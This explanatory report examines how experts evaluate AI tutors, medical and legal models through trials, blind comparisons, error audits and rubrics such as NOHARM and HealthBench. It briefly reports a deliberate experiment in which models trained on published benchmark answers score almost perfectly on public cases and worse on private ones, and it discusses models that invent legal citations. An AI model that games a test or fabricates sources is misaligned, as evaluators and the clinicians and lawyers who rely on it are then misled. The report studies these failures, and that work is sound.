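*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) collected both kinds of evidence on the same AI tutors. In the study, 2,383 adults took a test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. Each then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human expert, or watching unrelated videos, and took another test without help. Scores rose more with tutoring than with the videos, by 6.2 percentage points for AI tutors and 7.0 for human tutors.

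Separately, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems without knowing which model had written them. The experts had clear preferences between most of the AI tutors, but students' learning gains did not differ significantly from one tutor to another (p = 0.755). The experts particularly liked the materials from Anthropic's Opus models, and students taught by the three Opus tutors gained an average of 16.0, 13.6 and 12.6 points. Students disputed the practice answers of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, more often than any other tutor's, yet they gained an average of 13.0 points with it.

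The tutors may still differ in how well they teach. Each had only about 160 sessions, so the margin of error on the difference between two tutors is roughly three points, or half the entire benefit of AI tutoring. An hour may also be too short for a better lesson plan to matter, and nobody tested the participants again months later. No group practised alone for an hour, so some of the gain may have come from the practice problems rather than the tutors' explanations.

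A tutor's good replies can also make little difference because students don't ask for them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which was set to coach students instead of giving answers. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as with Khan Academy exercises without AI. Students messaged the tutor in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most of their messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

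Building the tutor into the exercises may help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested software that requires pupils to get several answers right in a row. This requirement alone did not improve later test results. Combining it with AI help produced the most encouraging results, but they were only marginally significant.

Ratings are still useful because they can show a developer which reply gave away the answer or misdiagnosed the student's mistake. An exam grade can't do that, and a trial may take so long that newer models have replaced the ones it tested. But ratings are far more common than measurements of outcomes. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of AI tutoring and found that 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, while only 34 measured any later outcome. Those outcomes included success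 on the task itself as well as learning.

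## Blind comparisons by physicians and law professors

Asking experts to compare answers without knowing who wrote them is a quicker way to judge the answers than running a trial. The experts don't need a reference answer, so an answer can win even if it looks nothing like what they would have written.

### Rating and choosing

Researchers hide who or what wrote each answer because experts may have opinions about AI or a particular product. They also put the answers in random order so that a habit of favouring the first one doesn't help any system. The experts either rate each answer on a scale or choose the better of two.

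When raters score answers on a scale, some are stricter than others, and if most answers get nearly full marks, the scores can't separate the good from the excellent. Having raters choose between two answers avoids these problems, but it only shows which answer they prefer. They would still prefer one even if both made the dangerous mistake of recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin.

The simplest way to summarise such choices is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. This can be unfair to a system that happens to face strong opponents, so researchers often fit a Bradley-Terry model as well. It gives each competitor a strength s and predicts

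P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If A beats B 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1. If B beats C equally often, the model predicts that A will beat C 90 per cent of the time, or odds of 9 to 1, even if no expert has compared those two.

Even when names are hidden, an answer's style can reveal who or what wrote it. In the 2025 tutoring competition, a program could usually tell which model or person had written a reply. A physician who uses one product every day may likewise recognise its layout.

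### Why a medical study added physicians

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested three general-purpose models against two AI tools made for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The first version of the study used 1,000 items from two public tests, MedQA (medical exam questions) and HealthBench (health conversations with marking criteria). GPT-5 scored highest, but no physician rated the answers.

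The study later appeared in Nature Medicine, with a *Peer Review File* that shows how the reviewers changed it. OpenAI had made HealthBench, the grader (GPT-4.1) and the winning model (GPT-5). One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity". Even if GPT-5 had never seen the questions, OpenAI might have trained it to give the kind of answer that its benchmark and grader reward. The other reviewer also wanted the paper to be clearer about OpenAI's double role, and the editor asked for a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

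The researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of three models from different companies, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the three models that the revised study was testing. The first reviewer replied that some circularity remained and that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence. The researchers agreed and now describe the HealthBench results as supplementary.

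For the physicians' ratings, the researchers took 100 questions that clinicians at the hospital system NYU Langone had asked its private version of GPT while caring for patients. These questions had never been public, so no model could have learned the answers from a published test. The researchers added a sixth system, Google's AI Overview, which appears above ordinary search results. Twelve US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of the twelve scored each answer from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, which gave 1,800 sets of ratings.

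| | Average rating | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, although they agreed only weakly about individual answers (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20). As with similarity scores, averaging over many answers gives a much more stable ranking of systems.

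Refusals may explain much of UpToDate's low score. If the average includes them and the physicians gave each refusal the lowest mark on every dimension, UpToDate's other answers averaged about 3.68, close to Gemini's. If refusals averaged 2 instead, the other answers averaged 3.44. Whether a refusal deserves a low mark depends on the question, since declining to guess can be the safest reply.

OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. If its overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three, still below the general-purpose models' overall scores. The researchers suggest that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge", but the physicians' written comments don't entirely support this. Among the 101 comments on low-scoring answers that the researchers sorted, OpenEvidence accounted for 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised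 answers, but also 12 of the 33 about missing safety information.

These counts are weak evidence because comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards. Medical Republic's *Ouch:LLMs start beating the doctor grade knowledge bots* reports the totals (8 for Gemini, 19 for Claude and 21 for ChatGPT) as numbers of errors. But one comment could count in several categories, so the totals are not counts of wrong answers.

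The physicians could also flag an answer as harmful or as containing invented information. The six systems did not differ significantly in how often they received either flag (p = 0.55 and p = 0.42). With only 100 questions and few flags, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### The vendors' objections

Both vendors criticized the study after Nature Medicine published it in June 2026. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. Its main scientific objection was that the general-purpose models might have been trained on the MedQA and HealthBench questions. The *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports that Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, argued that the models grading HealthBench "tend to reward family resemblance".

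Both points are reasonable, but neither applies to the stage in which physicians rated the answers, because the questions were unpublished and the raters were human. Two outside experts Spichak interviewed, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and the physician Adam Rodman, considered that stage the most compelling part of the study.

The objections to the 100 questions are harder to dismiss. OpenEvidence complained that the researchers hadn't properly explained how they chose the questions, and UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers published the marking scheme and some sample questions, but not the full set. The questions also came from clinicians who had chosen to ask GPT. If those clinicians had learned what GPT is good at and taken their other questions elsewhere, the sample would favour GPT and perhaps similar models.

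OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stood by the results and had disclosed their relevant interests as the journal required. Blinding offers some protection, because physicians can't deliberately favour a system they can't identify, but it doesn't prevent bias in the choice of questions.

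Another objection is that the systems received the questions in different ways. The researchers used the general-purpose models through a programming interface, but had to type questions into the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions or length limits may have affected the answers. One reviewer suggested matching the answers' length or format. The researchers declined, because layout and length are part of what a clinician gets from each product. Their reasoning makes sense for a hospital choosing a product, but keeping these differences makes it harder to tell whether the physicians preferred the medical content or the presentation. It may also have let some of them recognise a familiar tool.

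OpenEvidence has since published its own benchmark results. In September 2026, TechTarget reported that OpenEvidence's model had correctly answered all 660 MedQA questions in a test, while the three general-purpose models in the comparison scored between 99.1 and 99.7 per cent. These scores are so close to the maximum that MedQA results can no longer help much to settle the dispute.

### The opposite result

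A few weeks after the Nature Medicine article appeared, a second blind study ranked OpenEvidence first. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. The judges were 149 physicians in 36 states, who each saw questions from their own specialty. They compared two answers at a time on five qualities and could call them equal.

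For three of these qualities, the table gives the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A difference of 0 means as many wins as losses.

| | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 24.7 | 29.6 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | 3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

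OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, emailed the physicians, ran the survey and paid those who took part. The researchers had no affiliation with the company, fixed their analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. The low response rate is also a concern. Of the 12,000 physicians emailed, only 214 (1.8 per cent) responded, and they may like OpenEvidence's product more than those who ignored the email.

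About half of the judges had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 33.8 among those judges and 22.6 among the others. Familiarity may therefore have helped OpenEvidence, but it doesn't explain the whole lead.

Feng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict with the earlier study. Each study took its questions from one side's platform, and that side won. Question choice is unlikely to be the only reason, because OpenEvidence also led on accuracy by 14.1 points on 187 questions from HealthBench, which OpenAI made. Having physicians judge answers in their own specialty may also have mattered, since a cardiologist is more likely than a dermatologist to notice an outdated heart drug.

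Presentation could be just as important. Feng and colleagues obtained OpenEvidence's answers through a programming interface and displayed all the answers in the same format, which may have removed some of the poor layout that lowered OpenEvidence's clarity scores in the earlier study. They also used a June version of OpenEvidence and newer versions of GPT and Claude, while the physicians in the earlier study rated answers from February 2026.

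So both studies could be right about the answers they tested. A better test would mix questions from both platforms and have an independent group recruit the physicians. Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings, so other researchers can have new physicians judge the same answers.

### Sixteen contracts professors

In law, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with professors'. Sixteen professors from 14 US law schools, who all taught contracts from the same casebook, submitted questions that students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions submitted by other professors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a second Google system that could consult the casebook, answered all 40.

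One question was about an aunt who promises her nephew a monthly stipend if he quits his part-time job to study. A promise usually becomes a binding contract only if the other side gives something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. A professor could argue that the nephew gives up his job in exchange for the money. Another could argue that the stipend is a gift and quitting is just a condition for receiving it. Someone judging a blind comparison can prefer whichever argument is better.

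The professors then saw two anonymous answers side by side and chose the one they would rather give to a student, considering clarity, legal accuracy and usefulness for teaching. They never judged their own answers, and they had to choose one even if the two seemed equal. The researchers had asked the models to keep to the typical length of the professors' sample answers and had removed superficial differences in formatting.

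There were 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two models. Gemini won 75.9 per cent of its comparisons with professors, and NotebookLM won 74.8 per cent. Every judge preferred the models' answers overall, though one did so only 56 per cent of the time. The weakest professor's answers won 3 per cent of comparisons with the models, and the strongest professor's won 51 per cent. A Bradley-Terry ranking placed Gemini first, the best professor second and NotebookLM third.

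Judges could also flag an answer as likely to harm a student's learning. For each answer, Salinas and colleagues calculated the share of its judges who had flagged it, then averaged these shares. The average was 3.5 per cent for the models and 12.1 per cent for the professors. Individual professors' rates ranged from 1 to almost 40 per cent, and the lowest was below that of either model.

The professors were asked to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid doing research, which makes this a fairly easy contest for the models. These limits are realistic for a conversation after class, but the results are little evidence of what a professor could write in an hour. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and a disproportionate number taught at top-ranked schools. The 16 also seem to be co-authors of the paper, though they would have had difficulty influencing the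 result without knowing who had written each answer.

The study is also a limited test of judgement, because the professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer. Only ten of their labels were for questions that lacked a clear rule or depended on a vague standard. The models' advantage was similar for both kinds of question, but the second group is too small to support a firm conclusion.

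Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges shared a professional standard and did not just follow personal taste. Their evidence is that judges agreed more often than the lowest rate possible given how often the models won. If three-quarters of judges prefer the model's answer, that minimum is 50 per cent. This benchmark is too low, because judges who chose independently, each with a 75 per cent chance of picking the model, would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

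Actual agreement was about 65 per cent for hypothetical cases and for questions about legal doctrine, and 68 per cent for questions about particular cases or statutes. These figures are only slightly higher than independent choices would produce. Agreement was 77 per cent for policy questions, such as why courts disfavour punitive damages in contract law. The evidence for a shared standard is therefore strongest for policy questions, where a single reference answer would also be least suitable.

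### What experts may be rewarding

Longer answers did better in both pairwise studies. In the law study, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent (on a logarithmic scale) had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, other measured features being equal, which raises an even chance of winning to 65 per cent. In the medical study, OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was 35.9 when its answer was longer and 17.2 when it was shorter. Claude's was 7.1 when its answer was longer and −20.9 when it was shorter. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, which may be one reason it came last.

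A longer answer may be better because it includes a warning or an exception that the other omits. But length should matter less for accuracy than for completeness, since a short answer can be entirely correct. The physicians may have marked answers as more accurate because they seemed thorough. Bonis made a similar complaint about the Nature Medicine study, which in his view "confused clinical quality and complete-sounding answers", according to Medical Republic.

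Fluency is harder to measure. Ghassemi told Spichak that general-purpose models have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. Salinas and colleagues tested for effects of style by predicting the winner from length, structure, confident wording, reading ease and similar features. The models won more often than these features predicted, so the professors were probably responding partly to content. But the features came from word choice and sentence structure, and could easily miss much of what makes an answer persuasive.

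Confident wording had no clear effect. More surprisingly, answers were less likely to win if they used easier sentences, asked questions or broke the explanation into steps. A professor choosing an answer may prefer a complete explanation, even where a good tutor would give a hint.

A win also doesn't show how much better an answer was. When Feng and colleagues recalculated their results so that only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell from 24.7 to 9.6, because many of the original preferences were slight. The law professors couldn't record a slight preference or a tie, so a win rate of 75 per cent could reflect large differences in quality or small but consistent ones.

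Experts may also reward the appearance of authority. In the main medical comparison, physicians judged which answer had better sources without seeing the citations, so they could rely only on what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. OpenEvidence had its largest lead on sources. That lead grew from 38.8 to 59.3 when another group of physicians also saw the citations.

Neither group had much time to check whether the sources supported the answers. The median physician spent about two minutes on each comparison, including making all five judgements. In a trial run of the law study, each choice took about 45 seconds. Contracts professors know the famous first-year cases well enough to spot many mistakes from memory, but a lawyer reading about an unfamiliar statute would have to look it up.

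## Expert audits that count errors and weigh their harm

In an error audit, experts mark each error in an answer, classify it (as a false statement or an omission, for example) and rate how much harm it could do. Experts who are only asked which of two answers they prefer don't have to explain what is wrong with either.

The harm rating matters as much as the error count. Suppose a family doctor asks for advice about a patient whose mole has grown, darkened and started to bleed, which may mean skin cancer. The reference answer is "Refer urgently to dermatology. Photograph the mole, and advise factor 30 sunscreen, a hat and long sleeves." The table compares two other answers with this reference.

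| | Answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed referral | "Review again next year. Photograph the mole, and advise factor 30 sunscreen, a hat and long sleeves." | 0.76 | 0.75 | 1 severe | 24 |
| Trivial slips | "Refer urgently to dermatology. Sketch the mole, and advise factor 20 sunscreen, a cap and loose sleeves." | 0.76 | 0.50 | 4 mild | 4 |

Each answer shares 13 of its 17 words with the reference, so both have the same ROUGE-1 score. The first answer could leave a cancer untreated for a year, but its ROUGE-2 score is higher because its wrong words are all in one place. The first answer also does better on a plain count of errors, with one against four. The last column gives 1 point to a mild error, 8 to a moderate one and 24 to a severe one, so the second answer would need 20 more mild errors to score as badly as the first.

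### NOHARM: rating every possible action

These weights come from NOHARM, a test of how much harm medical advice from language models could do (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). The researchers started with 4,356 questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. They chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered unimportant details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then had to approve every case and its recommended treatment. In 61 per cent of cases they made minor changes to the recommendations or filled in missing details, so the cases are somewhat tidier than the original questions.

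To list everything a model might recommend, the researchers next asked eight language models for good and bad suggestions. They got 17,278 and merged the duplicates into 4,249 actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 (inappropriate) to 9 (appropriate), with 4 to 6 meaning uncertain. They also judged the harm of taking an inappropriate action and of leaving out an appropriate one. For a simple urinary infection, for example, prescribing opioids would be an error of commission, and failing to recommend a standard antibiotic would be an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

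The physicians rated actions instead of finished answers, so Wu and colleagues can score a new model without new physician ratings. A model grader matches the recommendations in each answer to the list of rated actions, and its matches agree closely with those made by physicians (kappa above 0.8).

One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, preventive drugs and frequent checks. Wu and colleagues present this as the weaker answer, although its precautions make it look careful.

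### How often the advice could do severe harm

The first version of the study tested 31 models. The best made at least one severe error in about 9 per cent of cases and the worst in 22 per cent. Wu and colleagues also scored a control that recommended only reassurance, which made a severe error in about 29 per cent of cases. By this measure every model was safer than doing nothing, but that is a weak standard when a doctor has already decided that the patient needs a specialist's opinion. The weakest models made a higher total of severe errors than the control, about 40 against 29, but in fewer cases.

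These percentages describe what could happen if a doctor followed the answer exactly and added nothing. Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world rates of harm.

Omissions made up 76.6 per cent of the severe errors and about half of all harmful errors. The list of actions partly explains this, because omissions made up 63.9 per cent of severe errors even for a program that chose actions at random. The grader also often marks an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway.

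Still, the models' share is well above the random one, and the best models did better largely because they missed fewer necessary tests. Omissions are also hard for a reader to notice, since an incomplete answer can look complete. OpenAI's o3 mini was the best of the 31 models at avoiding actions of doubtful value, but it recommended all the highly appropriate actions in only 28 per cent of cases, the lowest figure of any model.

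Averages can hide a dangerous gap on one topic. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm of omissions in each scenario from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several scenarios but 4 in one about harm reduction, where Claude Opus scored 1.

Ten internists answered 30 of the NOHARM cases using search engines and reference works but no AI. On an index of avoided harm, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the physicians scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The average model was also 15.6 points more likely than the physicians to give a complete plan. The internists were generalists, and the cases were questions that a generalist had found hard enough to refer, so these results don't show that models are safer than the specialists who normally answer such questions.

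### What the second version changed

Wu and colleagues released a revised version in 2026, with newer models and a larger study of physicians.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with a severe error, best model | 9% | 2.9% |
| Cases with a severe error, worst model | 22% | 24.6% |
| Cases with a severe error, doing nothing | 29% | 37% |
| Omissions among severe errors | 77% | Over 80% |
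| Physicians tested | 10 | 101 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the figure for doing nothing rises from 29 to 37 per cent. Newer models can't have made doing nothing more dangerous, so the rise must come from changes in the test or its scoring. The best model's improvement is probably real, because it goes in the opposite direction, but its exact size is unclear.

The main score is now a severity-weighted F1, which combines the share of appropriate actions that the answer covers with the share of its matched recommendations that the physicians considered appropriate. A recommendation with the right drug but the wrong dose gets half credit. Wu and colleagues chose weights of 1, 8 and 24 because slightly different weights barely changed the ranking of models. The 24 is therefore not an estimate of how much worse a severe harm is for the patient, so a hospital more concerned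 about rare disasters could reasonably choose a larger number.

Specialised clinical tools did better than general-purpose models in the second version. This agrees with the blind comparison in which OpenEvidence came first and conflicts with the earlier one in which general-purpose models won. Instructions may explain some of the conflict, since the general-purpose models did best only when told to give a complete plan, while many of the clinical tools did better without such instructions.

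In the new physician study, 101 generalists each wrote plans for six cases, some with AI and some without. Access to AI improved their scores, but many physicians made little use of it. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their actual plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone.

Companies already advertise their NOHARM results, which gives them a reason to train their models for the test. Wu and colleagues have published 30 per cent of the cases and kept the rest private. To see how cheating would affect scores, they gave one model the published answers and trained another on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the other models in the study showed this pattern.

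In November 2026, the medical publisher Medscape announced that its own model had scored 88.6 per cent, ahead of the closest published rival at 86.2 per cent, according to PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*. If this is the benchmark's main F1 score, it combines mild and severe errors, so a hospital would still need to know how often the model makes severe ones.

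### Using radiologists' error counts to test metrics

Radiology reports suit error counting because they consist largely of separate findings, such as "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung). Researchers have therefore used radiologists' error counts to test automatic metrics. If a metric works, it should give worse scores to reports with more clinically significant errors.

The standard dataset for these audits is ReXVal, from 2023. Six radiologists compared 200 chest X-ray reports with the original reports on 50 studies. They counted significant and insignificant errors in six categories, including false findings, omissions, wrong locations and wrong severity (*FineRadScore*, 2024). The 200 reports are real reports on other patients, not the output of language models, and the dataset's makers picked them because one of four automatic metrics had scored them as very similar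 to the original (*RadRef*, 2026). *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) uses a newer collection, RadEvalExpert, which has error counts for 624 reports written by models.

In *CRIMSON*, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) compared several metrics with the counts of significant errors in ReXVal. They also wrote RadJudge, a set of 30 difficult cases that test whether a metric ranks reports as three radiologists did. The table gives each metric's range of absolute Kendall correlations across ReXVal's four groups of 50 reports and the number of RadJudge cases it got right.

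| | Correlation with significant errors | RadJudge cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.13–0.52 | 4 |
| BERTScore | 0.46–0.58 | 6 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54–0.67 | 2 |
| GREEN (a model-based score) | 0.62–0.70 | 10 |
| CRIMSON | 0.61–0.71 | 30 |

ROUGE-L does surprisingly well on ReXVal, given how weakly word overlap correlates with physicians' ratings elsewhere. Report length may partly explain this. *RaTEScore* (2024) notes that ReXVal reports under ten words commonly have no errors, while those over 25 words average more than three. Any score that tends to be lower for long reports will therefore partly track the error count, even if it can't detect errors. ROUGE-L's two passes out of 30 on RadJudge suggest that it often misses them. CRIMSON's perfect result on RadJudge is less informative, because the same researchers designed both the metric and the test around the same principles.

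CRIMSON uses a language model to find errors and weighs each finding by its urgency and by the patient's age and reason for the scan. Hardening of the aorta has no weight in a 75-year-old, because it is normal at that age, but may count as a finding that needs action in a 25-year-old. Urgent findings have a weight of 1, non-urgent findings that need action 0.5, and minor findings 0.25. An urgent finding counts as much as four minor ones, while a severe error in NOHARM counts as much as 24 mild ones. The two scales measure slightly different things, but the gap shows how much scores depend on the choice of weights.

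Weighing errors helped only modestly on ReXVal. CRIMSON's plain error count correlated at 0.72 to 0.74 with the radiologists' count of significant errors, and its weighted count correlated at 0.77 to 0.80. GREEN's plain count did almost as well as the weighted count, at 0.71 to 0.80. With 50 reports in each group, these differences could be due to chance. ReXVal is a limited test of severity because it divides errors only into significant and insignificant. Li and colleagues add that it doesn't record why the radiologists thought an error was significant.

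The newest work extends error counting to CT scans, whose reports are longer. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) had a language model write three versions of each of 100 CT reports, planting up to seven errors in each version. Two radiologists read every version without knowing which errors were planted. In 600 readings they recorded 1,582 errors but rated only 29 per cent of them significant, although every planted error was supposed to be significant. Language models apparently can't be relied on to decide which errors matter to a radiologist.

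Corbière and colleagues also built a grader that matches the findings in two reports and rates the importance of each difference, taking into account why the doctor ordered the scan. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error if the doctor wanted to rule out a blood clot in the lung, but might not matter for another patient. On ReXVal, and on significant errors in the CT reports, the grader agreed with radiologists about as well as they agreed with one another. Radiologists who checked its work on 60 studies confirmed 93.6 per cent of the errors it counted, though that figure doesn't cover errors it missed.

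When Corbière and colleagues used the grader on 13 models that write CT reports, most made a higher number of significant errors than a standard template that calls every scan normal. Several of the ten chest X-ray models did better than the template. The CT models' main problem was unsupported findings, which outnumbered their correct ones. In NOHARM, by contrast, omissions caused most of the severe harm, so an audit that looks for only one kind of error could miss the main danger in a different task.

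### Invented cases and real cases that don't support the claim

Legal audits check whether the authority that an answer cites exists and whether it supports the claim. Suppose an answer tells a tenant that a landlord who returns a deposit late always owes three times the amount, and cites a court decision. If the model invented the decision, a search of a complete legal database will find nothing. But the decision may be real, and the court may have awarded three times the deposit only because the landlord acted dishonestly. A lawyer would then have to read the decision to discover that it doesn't support the claim.

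A source can also be real and relevant but too narrow for the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule sets that deadline for most civil cases, but the limit is 60 days if the US government is a party. The paper argues that evaluators should check whether the source justifies the claim for the court, date and stage of the case in question. By that standard, a real dissenting opinion or agency web page may be too weak to support a statement of what the law is.

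Magesh and colleagues at Stanford conducted the best-known audit of commercial legal research tools. These tools search legal databases before answering, and their makers had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the audited tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. It also cites a rate of at least 58 per cent for general-purpose models, but that figure comes from a separate study, so the difference doesn't show how much searching the databases helped.

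*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) wrongly describes the Stanford audit's 17 to 33 per cent as a rate of fabricated citations. The audit also counted answers that were wrong or that cited a real source for something it didn't support. A law firm using software that only confirms that each case exists would still be left with those other errors. The rate also gives a bad citation for an undisputed point the same weight as one for a filing deadline, though an error about the deadline could lose the case.

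*Commit or Abstain?* found that the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 had a higher rate than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, so current models may do better. The kind of error may also be changing, since invented provisions were rare in the Colombian test.

Developers have tried to automate the audit, which matters more now that courts punish lawyers for invented citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, based on the kinds of mistakes they had found in real court filings. GPT-5, working in steps with search tools, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors but had an F1 of only 55.0 per cent. If both figures describe the same set of decisions, its precision was about 41 per cent,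 so roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all five models tested had trouble with the subtler errors.

Checking whether a citation supports a claim is difficult even when the case is known to be real. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) asks models whether a particular page of a decision supports a claim, and finds that they accept citations to the right case but the wrong page. A page on the same subject can look convincing even if it only summarises the losing side's argument.

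The legal database an auditor uses also affects the result. If an answer cites 100 real cases and the database contains only 90 of them, an automatic check will wrongly flag the other ten as invented. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* argues that reported hallucination rates depend on the database's coverage. Liu and colleagues note that AI systems and people without subscriptions to commercial databases are at a disadvantage, so a tenant checking an answer at home may be unable to tell an invented case from a real one behind a paywall.

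## Scoring answers against criteria written by experts

When experts count errors or compare answers, they usually have to read every new model's answers. With a rubric, they write the criteria for each question once, and other people or a language model can then apply those criteria to any number of answers.

### How the points add up

Experts assign points to each criterion, positive for something a good answer does and negative for a mistake. A grader marks each criterion as met or not met, so an answer "meets" a negative criterion by making the mistake. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total positive points available. The table applies a short rubric to one answer to the question about warfarin and back pain.

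| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Recommends paracetamol | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Asks how the injury happened | +3 | No | 0 |
| Gives a daily limit for paracetamol that is too high | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The score is (10 + 5 − 8)/18, or 0.39. Asking about the injury would raise it to 0.56, while correcting the daily limit would raise it to 0.83, so under this rubric, the wrong limit is the more serious problem.

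An answer that met only the last criterion would score −8/18, or −0.44, and evaluators treat negative scores differently. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of AI systems that search the medical literature, raises any negative score to 0. In one of its tests, *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 current models, averages all the scores first and applies the limit of 0 only to the average. If a model scored −0.44 on one question and a perfect 1 on another, its average would be 0.50 by the first method and 0.28 by the second. The second method is better at exposing dangerous answers, because the first gives a harmful answer the same 0 as a useless one.

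Different graders will give the same marks only if the criteria are clear. LexRubric, the set of Chinese legal questions, requires separate criteria for citing a provision, identifying its conditions and applying it to the facts. Otherwise a grader would have to guess how to mark an answer that cites the right provision but misapplies it. Gumus tested whether an empty answer met any of the criteria. The model grader at first marked an empty answer as a refusal to help for 14 of 30 questions, so Gumus reworded the criterion to require an explicit refusal.

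### HealthBench and the length of answers

The best-known medical test of this kind is OpenAI's HealthBench. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation (Zheng, Li and colleagues, *ClinConsensus*, 2026). The criteria cover things such as factual accuracy, following instructions and telling people to seek more urgent care when they need it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

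HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as close to a "noise ceiling", where noise in the test keeps better models from scoring much higher. *InclusionMed* left it out after eight models of very different strength got similar scores, and used HealthBench Professional instead, which OpenAI also recommends. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work, each with its own criteria written by physicians.

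Long answers have an advantage on both tests because they have more chances to meet positive criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, with scores from 0 to 100, the formula is

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000)/500

where length is the number of characters in the answer. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which cost it 3.5 points. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The original HealthBench has a larger adjustment of 2.99 points for every 500 characters.

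| | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted | Original, unadjusted | Original, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

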